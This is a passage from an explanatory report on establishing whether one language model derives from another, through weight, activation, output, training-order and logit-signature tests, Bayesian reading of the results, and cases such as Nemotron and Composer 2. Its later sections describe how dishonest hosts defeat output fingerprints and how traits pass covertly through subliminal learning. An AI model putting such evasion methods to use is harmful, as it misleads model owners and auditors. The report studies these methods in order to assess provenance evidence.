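where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. If the suspect is independent of the shuffle, $\phi$ should be close to zero. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. To reduce it, the tester can replace $\log\mu(x_i)$ with $\log(\mu(x_i)/\mu_0(x_i))$, where $\mu_0$ is a reference model known to be independent. This cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

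There is no need to reshuffle the examples thousands of times, because a standard formula turns the correlation from $n$ examples into a p-value through

$$t = \phi\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\phi^2}}.$$

The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.02, 1,000 examples give $t=0.6$, which is not statistically significant, but 100,000 examples give $t=6.3$ and a p-value of about $10^{-10}$.

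Pythia, a family of models with public training data, provides good hard negatives. Its developers trained one series on the Pile, a large text collection, and another on a deduplicated copy, each in its own random order. The table gives p-values for several models tested against both orders.

| Model | Order of the full Pile | Order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | $9.6\times10^{-24}$ | 0.15 |
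| Pythia-12B | $1.3\times10^{-184}$ | 0.95 |
| Pythia-12B, deduplicated | 0.93 | $7.6\times10^{-158}$ |
| Pythia-2.8B, labelled deduplicated | $1.2\times10^{-60}$ | 0.91 |
| Pythia-6.9B after preference training | $1.5\times10^{-132}$ | 0.63 |
| fin-pythia-1.4b, a finance fine-tune | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The test distinguishes models with the same architecture and nearly the same training data. It also suggests that the public Pythia-2.8B model labelled as trained on deduplicated text was trained on the full Pile.

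Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and 12 of OLMo, another family with public data. For all but four of the Pythia children, the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ against at least one of the orders that applied. The four exceptions were all 1.4B models. The three with the weakest results, which include the finance model in the table, also predicted ordinary text much worse than their parents did. Kuditipudi and colleagues see this as the trade-off for evading the test. All the OLMo children had p-values below $10^{-4}$.

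The paper's main text gives the number of queries for Pythia as 100,000 tokens, but its appendix gives 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens. The appendix must be right, because a p-value of $10^{-184}$ from 100,000 tokens would take a correlation of about 0.65, far above the range the paper reports. Counted the same way, most OLMo tests used 64 million tokens, and those on version 1.7 used 320 million. If a service returns only predicted tokens, the tester can estimate probabilities from them, and even a rough estimate from a single query gave low p-values.

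One version of OLMo trained for another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data, yet the order of that first pass was still detectable in the final model, with a p-value below $10^{-4}$ from 256 million tokens. Alibaba could try the same test in the Pangu dispute if it has kept the order of Qwen2.5-14B's training examples, but Huawei's 13 trillion tokens of training would make detection much harder.

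A match identifies a training order, which several models can share. Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-12B were trained separately, but both match the order of the full Pile. A distilled student might match too, because its teacher's text carries some trace of the order, as the tests on text alone show. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test this.

The test also depends on an honest record of the training order. A dishonest claimant could score texts with the suspect model, sort them by probability, and present the result as a training order. To rule this out, the parent's developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the order before releasing the model. Many developers don't want to disclose their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. Checking the claim would still require the full record behind the hash, or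 a separate hash for that part.

### Tests on text alone

Sometimes the tester cannot prompt the suspect model and has only text it generated. Models occasionally repeat phrases from their training data, more often from data seen later in training. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore counted how many eight-token phrases in the text matched each batch of the parent's training data, and correlated the counts with the order of the batches.

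The test needs a lot of text. The paper reports that several hundred thousand tokens are enough, but its results for a 6.9B Pythia model suggest more. The median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After the model had trained further, for 43% as many steps as the test covered, the median p-value was still 0.29 with 19.2 million tokens. The method could estimate how much of a website's text comes from a model, but not whether a model wrote a particular short post.

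A more sensitive test repeats the end of the parent's training run several times with reshuffled data. If the text came from the parent, it should be more probable under the parent than under these copies. The score is

$$z = \frac{\chi(\mu_0) - \text{mean of } \chi(\mu_1),\dots,\chi(\mu_k)}{\text{standard deviation of } \chi(\mu_1),\dots,\chi(\mu_k)},$$

where $\mu_0$ is now the parent, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the reshuffled copies, and $\chi$ is the log-probability that a model gives to the text. With tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. But when the suspect had been fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the parent's training data, the test lost its power even with 32,000 tokens.

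For a larger test, the researchers used existing versions of OLMo 2 trained on different shuffles of the same final 50 billion tokens. With 640 tokens of text, they report a median p-value of 0.0014 for the 7B model. This is too low, because there were only two reshuffled copies. An exact test with two copies can't give a p-value below 1/3, since the parent would rank first of three by chance a third of the time. Even if the log-probabilities follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from two values is so uncertain that the same score gives a p-value of about 0.12. A convincing test needs many more copies, and each one requires repeating part of the training run.

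### Traits that pass between models with the same starting weights

Shared starting weights can also affect what one model learns from another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a number sequence, then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The trait generally didn't transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, and according to Cloud and colleagues they share the same initialization.

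The mathematics explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\theta_0$ are the student's starting weights and $\delta$ is small. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The dot product of this movement with $\delta$ is

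$$\eta\,\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the argument fails.

A tester who can fine-tune a suspect model could test for shared ancestry by giving a candidate parent an unusual trait, having it write unrelated data, and fine-tuning the suspect on that data. If the suspect picked up the trait, the two models probably began from the same or similar weights, although either could be the ancestor, or both could descend from a third model. A failure would be only weak evidence against shared ancestry. Schrodi and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually stop the transfer.

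The same effect weakens evidence from unusual behaviour. A suspect that shares a rare quirk with a model may have inherited it with the weights, or it may be a sibling that learned it from the model's outputs, even if those outputs never mention the quirk. If a distilled student started from the same base as the marked model, it is also less certain that the student will fail to learn a planted key.

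### A signature of one exact model

A model's log-probabilities, the logarithms of its next-token probabilities, can identify it much more precisely. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use the last steps of the computation. Normalization scales the final activation to a fixed length, which can be set to 1, so every normalized activation $\hat x$ lies on a sphere. The model then computes its logits as

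$$W(\gamma\odot\hat x+\beta),$$

where $W$ is the final matrix, $\gamma$ scales each coordinate and $\beta$ shifts it. This stretches the sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the residual stream, and every output of the model lies on it.

To check an output, the tester reverses the stretching and checks whether the result has length 1. Suppose model A stretches the first of two coordinates by 3 and leaves the second alone. The output $(1.8, 0.8)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, so it could have come from A. Model B stretches the first coordinate by 2. Reversing that gives $(0.9, 0.8)$, which has length about 1.2, so the output did not come from B.

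Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The model that produced an output was always closer to it than the other models were, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the last checkpoint of OLMo 2 from the one before. It needs only a single prediction, but the tester must have log-probabilities for thousands of possible next tokens. At the time of the paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider offering log-probabilities, and only for a few models.

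Forging such an output is very hard when the weights are secret. For a closed model with a residual stream as wide as Llama-3-70B's, reconstructing the ellipse would take about 34 million outputs, estimated to cost over $16 million, and thousands of years of computation with current methods. If the parent's weights are public, anyone can calculate its ellipse directly.

A suspect model whose outputs lie on the parent's ellipse almost certainly has a copy of the parent's output layer, but many real children would fail this test. Fine-tuning that changes $W$, $\gamma$ or $\beta$ gives the child a new ellipse, so its outputs would no longer lie on its parent's. By Finlayson and colleagues' formula, only changes to these output-layer parameters erase the signature, though they say more broadly that modifying a model's parameters does. A LoRA fine-tune that leaves the final matrix and the last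 normalization step unchanged has exactly the same ellipse as its parent, however much its behaviour changes. Finlayson and colleagues did not test any fine-tuned models against their parents.

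## How much each kind of evidence proves

A test of descent gives a score or a p-value, but people in a dispute want to know how likely it is that the suspect model descends from the alleged parent. That probability also depends on how often the test wrongly matches independent models and how plausible descent was before the test.

### From a test result to a probability

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. Let $\pi$ be the probability of descent before the test (the prior), $d$ the share of true children that the test detects and $f$ its false-positive rate. After a positive result,

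$$P(\text{descent}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Benchmarks give only a rough estimate of $f$. modelDNA made no errors on 107 unrelated pairs, which puts the 95% upper bound on $f$ at about 2.8%, because a test with that rate would make no errors on 107 independent pairs about 5% of the time.

Suppose someone compares models with a long list of possible parents, with no particular suspect, and 1 comparison in 100 involves a real parent and child. In 10,000 comparisons there are 100 true pairs, and we assume the test finds them all. At a false-positive rate of 2.8%, it also flags 277 of the 9,900 unrelated pairs, so only about 27% of its matches are real. At a rate of 0.1%, about 91% of its matches would be real, but 107 pairs are too few to tell these two rates apart. Guaranteeing that 95% of matches are real, with the same share of true pairs, would take about 5,600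 independent unrelated pairs without a false positive.

Two other weight comparisons also had no false positives, on fewer pairs. Zeng and colleagues had no errors on AWM's 90 unrelated pairs. In Cisco's test of its Model Provenance Kit, the tool missed four of 55 related pairs and linked none of the 56 unrelated pairs. The table applies Bayes' rule with each test's upper bound on $f$ and the share of true pairs it detected.

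| Test | Unrelated pairs | Upper bound on false-positive rate | Chance of descent, prior 1 in 100 | Chance of descent, prior 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | 107 | 2.8% | 27% | 97% |
| AWM | 90 | 3.3% | 24% | 97% |
| Model Provenance Kit | 56 | 5.2% | 15% | 95% |

These bounds assume independent pairs, but modelDNA's pairs are not independent. Bin Adil and Aamir scored 13 derived models and their eight candidate parents against each other. A derived model is so close to its parent that comparing it with a wrong candidate nearly repeats the comparison between its true parent and that candidate, and the eight candidates form only 28 pairs. With 28 effective trials, the upper bound on the false-match rate would be 10%. At that rate, if the prior were 1 in 100, a match would mean a 9% chance of descent.

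Good grounds for suspicion change the result much more than a better test does. Users had noticed Llama3-V's renamed variables and copied special symbols before anyone compared its answers with MiniCPM's, so a prior far above 1 in 100 was justified. But those grounds have to be separate from the test. If someone suspects a model because its weight statistics look familiar, a second statistic computed from the same weights adds little.

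### Two fingerprints of the Nemotron models

Two positive tests are stronger evidence than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a candidate has a 1 in 100 prior probability of being the parent, and each test has a 2.8% false-positive rate. If the tests' errors are independent, two matches raise the probability to about 93%. If both tests always make the same mistakes, it stays at 27%, the same as after one match.

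In August 2026 Chang and colleagues published a comparison of Cisco's Model Provenance Kit and VAIL's fingerprinting test, which examine different parts of a model. Two of the four researchers work at Cisco and two at VAIL, so both companies were assessing their own products. The researchers ran the tests on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some of these models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama and some from weights that NVIDIA trained itself.

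The Kit's score is a weighted average of five signals from the model weights: the geometry of the token embeddings, the sizes of those embeddings, the normalization weights, how the size of the weights varies with depth, and the cosine similarity between samples of matching layers.

VAIL runs each model on the same fixed input tokens and collects the logits. From these it extracts a linear approximation of the model, in effect a matrix $A$ that stands in for the whole network. An eigenvalue of $A$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Av=\lambda v$. The fingerprint is a vector built from the absolute values of the eigenvalues, and VAIL compares two such vectors to get a similarity from 0 to 1. For example, the matrices

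$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}3&5\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

both have the eigenvalues 3 and 2, so they would have the same fingerprint although they compute different things. Like singular values, eigenvalues discard information about directions. Chang and colleagues call this fingerprint behavioural, but it needs logits, so a tester who receives only text can't compute it.

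For each Nemotron model, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours were Qwen models, looking at the closest 15 of the 184 models in the Kit's catalogue and the closest 100 of the 1,159 in VAIL's.

| Nemotron models built from | Qwen share of neighbours, weight signals | Qwen share of neighbours, inference signals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
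| Llama weights | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tests put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documentation predicts. When the researchers shuffled the shares among the groups 100,000 times, no shuffle produced an ordering as strong for the weight signals, and only one did for the inference signals. On VAIL's measure, Qwen models made up 14.9% of the neighbours of Google's models, exactly their share of the catalogue, and only 2.2% of the neighbours of Meta's, so they do not appear unusually often as neighbours of every developer's models.

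The result is convincing for the groups but is weak evidence about any single model. On the weight signals, Qwen-derived Nemotron models had an average of three Qwen models among their 15 neighbours, where two would be normal. The share for individual models ranged from 7% to 33%, the same range as for models with NVIDIA's own weights. On VAIL's measure, at least one Qwen-derived model had no Qwen neighbours. The shares are probably low because Nemotron models that share a Qwen parent are close to each other, and the study counts them as NVIDIA models. The confidence intervals around the averages are too narrow, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, because many of the models are variants from one series.

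### Could synthetic data explain the NVIDIA-native result?

The models with NVIDIA's own weights had no excess of Qwen neighbours on the weight signals but a clear excess on VAIL's (20.4% against 14.9%). NVIDIA documents that it has used Qwen models to generate training data. Training on text written by Qwen could explain this pattern, because it could make a model's predictions more like Qwen's without giving it any of Qwen's weights.

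All nine of the Kit's NVIDIA models are among VAIL's ten, so the choice of models does not explain the difference between the tests. The different catalogues, neighbourhood sizes or fingerprints could explain it. The ten models also represent fewer than ten separate projects, because four are versions of Nemotron Nano v2 and two are versions of one Hindi model. The Qwen share among the ten ranged from 1% to 38%.

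The Llama-based models are some evidence against a strong effect. Chang and colleagues note that these models may also have learned from Qwen-written data, yet only 3.9% of their neighbours were Qwen models. If they did learn from it, its effect did not outweigh what they inherited from Llama. To settle the question, researchers would need to train two copies of one starting model, one on Qwen's text and one on comparable text from elsewhere, and check whether only the first moves closer to Qwen on VAIL's measure.

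Until then, a high score on VAIL's measure is evidence of some connection to Qwen, which may be through weights or data. Cisco says in its summary of the study that similarity is evidence, not causal proof.

### Eight methods on one benchmark

Researchers usually test their own methods on their own pairs of models, so the results are hard to compare. For *SoK*, a survey of fingerprinting methods, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight methods on the same 149 models, all built from seven base models by fine-tuning, merging, quantization and other changes. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to their results, at a 1% false-positive rate and with a prior of 1 in 100.

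| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Children detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Chance of descent after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | weights | 0.995 | 99.2% | 50% |
| HuRef | weights | 0.994 | 94.3% | 49% |
| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 63.4% | 39% |
| Gradient method | gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% | 27% |
| TRAP | outputs | 0.712 | 22.7% | 19% |
| MET | outputs | 0.654 | 35.6% | 26% |
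| LLMmap | outputs | 0.632 | 25.3% | 20% |
| SEF | outputs | 0.581 | 28.2% | 22% |

At this prior, a match from even the best method doesn't settle whether one model descends from the other, because a 1% error rate on many unrelated pairs produces as many false matches as true ones. The methods differ more in how many real children they miss. If PDF finds no match, descent becomes very unlikely, whereas TRAP misses about three quarters of real children.

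The output methods' overall accuracies of 82% to 89% make them look much better than their AUROC does. If the 149 models are spread evenly over the seven base models, six pairs in seven are unrelated, so a program that always answered "independent" would be right 86% of the time.

REEF did worse than in its original paper, with an AUROC of 0.750 when the parent was Llama-2-7b. For the same parent, *REEF* reported a gap of nearly 0.8 between children and unrelated models. Shao and colleagues suggest that giving every model the same inputs makes independent models' activations more alike, which agrees with Picozzi's measurements. REEF's AUROC also varied with the kind of change, from 0.986 for adapters to 0.843 for full fine-tuning.

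The output methods did little better than chance on fully fine-tuned children, with AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.619. They did better when the parent was an instruction-tuned model, probably because such models answer more consistently than base models. The survey did not include the next-token comparison of Nikolić and colleagues, which did much better in its own tests, and it left out planted keys by design, so these results don't apply to every test based on outputs.

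The weight methods' near-perfect scores also depend on the choice of unrelated models. The benchmark has no unrelated pair that is as easy to mistake for relatives as OpenLLaMA and Llama-2-7b. *Who Built This Model?* (August 2026), which proposes its own weight fingerprint, argues that existing weight measures fail to tell models apart in many lineage comparisons.

### The five cases compared

The table compares the five kinds of evidence across the five cases from the beginning. "Untested" means that none of the experiments discussed so far gives a separate result for that combination.

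| Case | Weights | Activations | Circuits | Outputs | Run-specific traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned child | Recognized reliably, less so after very long retraining | Usually recognized | Kept in three children on one task; largely changed by conversion to diffusion | Most children found with thousands of prompts; many planted keys survive | Usually recognized, if the tester has the training order or both models' internals |
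| Merged child | Recognized; proportions recoverable if the parents are on the list | Similar to every parent, and probably to their siblings | One experiment, no more overlap with a parent than chance | Most planted keys survive at half weight or more | Untested |
| Independent model, same architecture | Rejected by measures that keep directions; singular values can mistake it for a child | CKA can be high; refusal directions are unrelated | Different heads in six small models | Can agree closely, so the test needs good controls | No match, unless the runs shared a seed or data order |
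| Distilled student, fresh weights | No trace | Untested | Untested | Resembles its teacher; whether it learns a planted key is untested | Untested |
| Disguised child | Plain cosine fails; measures that cancel or undo the disguise work | CKA unaffected; refusal directions fail if coordinates are reordered | Untested | Unaffected, since the function is the same | Training order unaffected in principle; seed traces fail if coordinates are reordered |

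Weights give the strongest evidence in four of the five rows, if the tester can obtain them and uses a measure that keeps directions. Circuits have the least support, because nobody has used the same method to measure how often a parent's circuit appears in its children and how often it appears in independent models. Testing for circuits also takes far more work than computing a cosine, so at present circuits are more useful for explaining what a child inherited than for identifying its parent.

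The row for distilled students has the most gaps. The usual test models, such as DeepSeek's distilled versions of Qwen and Llama, started from the smaller model's weights. Shao and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 for both weight methods on distilled models, but they count a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of its parameters. The perfect score therefore shows that the methods can find a student's parent, but not whether they can find its teacher.

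### Distillation and long retraining

Recent public accusations have mostly concerned distillation, which weight comparisons can't detect when the student starts from fresh weights, and the evidence for them has come from other sources. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported for CNN that in February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Account records of this kind can show who collected the answers, but not how much a particular model learned from them.

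In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reported the claim and noted that Moonshot had not responded. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. One pseudonymous commentator objected that K3 was already in internal evaluation by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to be distilled.

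The best evidence would be Moonshot's training records or Anthropic's account logs, matched to the dates of K3's training. K3's weights are public, but comparing them with Fable's would not settle the claim, even if Anthropic allowed it. Similar answers from the two models would also be weak evidence.

A child model that has been retrained for a long time still inherited its parent's weights, but the trace gradually fades, as CodeLlama's weakened residual score and seed trace showed. The pairs that Cisco's Kit missed included one kind in which the child's developers had rebuilt the vocabulary for continued pretraining in a specialist field.

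The longer a child model was retrained, the weaker a negative result is as evidence against descent. For example, a negative result divides the odds of descent by about 100 if the test detects 99% of lightly fine-tuned children, but only by about 2 if it detects half of the heavily retrained ones.

### When someone removes the fingerprint

Most of the experiments so far involve ordinary changes, made by people who were not trying to hide anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods that identify a model from its outputs against a dishonest host who offers a marked model to customers while trying to evade detection. The host has the model's weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but doesn't know the owner's secrets. For nine of the methods, including Perinucleus keys, MergePrint, Instructional Fingerprinting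 and ProFLingo, 94% to 100% of the owner's checks failed, and the models remained almost as useful to customers. The tenth was a watermark, a statistical pattern that the owner trains into a model's answers on chosen subjects, and 65% of its checks failed.

If the suspect gives the secret response, that is still strong evidence of descent despite these failures, because the attacks hide a real mark and don't create a false one. If it doesn't, the owner learns almost nothing, since a copy run by a host trying to evade detection would also fail nearly every check.

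Watermarks may hold up better than single keys. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports detecting its watermark every time in three models, even after full fine-tuning on French conversations. Instructional Fingerprinting worked at most 40% of the time after the same fine-tuning. The tests also included paraphrased answers and altered prompts, but the watermark's designers chose the attacks. The 65% failure rate for a watermark in the attack study is another reason to wait for outside tests.

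The attack study did not test methods that read weights or activations. For these, Bin Adil and Aamir combine several kinds of signal, so that an evader has to defeat them all. They also consider it informative when two models have low direct similarity but high similarity in measures that survive a disguise, such as singular values. A reordered copy would show this pattern, but so does the independently trained OpenLLaMA when compared with Llama-2-7b. The pattern therefore justifies running a test like AWM but isn't evidence of concealment by itself.

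### What counts as proof

Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution defines descent and accepts three kinds of evidence for it. The first is official documentation in which the releasing organization names the parent and the method of derivation. The second is verification of the model files, by matching hashes, comparing the models layer by layer or rerunning a script that derives the child from the parent. The third is an authoritative third-party analysis that has passed peer review or is widely cited. Similar architectures and names are not enough, and Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity between weights isn't either.

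Cisco's standard is strict, but its boundaries are unclear. It counts a layer-by-layer comparison as verification, but the result is usually a set of similarity scores, and Cisco does not say when these become more than statistical similarity. A cosine similarity of 0.9986 between Llama-2-7b and Vicuna leaves little doubt, but Pangu's correlation of 0.927 is far from conclusive. Wide citation is also a poor test of quality, since the dispute over Pangu made the original analysis well known without making it more reliable.

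When the evidence is ambiguous, the Constitution labels the two models independent. Cisco reasons that a false accusation can immediately lead to a licensing claim or a security alert, whereas manual reviews and audits may still catch a missed link. This protects developers, but the "independent" label then covers both models known to be independent and models whose origin nobody could establish. If researchers use such labels to test a fingerprint, some of its apparent false positives will be models that were in fact derived from the parent. modelDNA separates these cases by reporting doubtful ones as inconclusive, and even a positive result means only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from the parent.

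The dispute over the origin of Composer 2, the coding model Cursor released in 2026, ended without any fingerprint evidence. Cursor's announcement did not mention a base model. Within hours, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer known as Fynn found an internal model name in the service's responses that referred to reinforcement learning and to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base. He said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement.

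The internal name would not have met Cisco's standard, because a developer can name a model anything. But it raised the probability of descent enough for people to press Cursor for an answer. The statements from both companies then supplied the documentation the standard requires.
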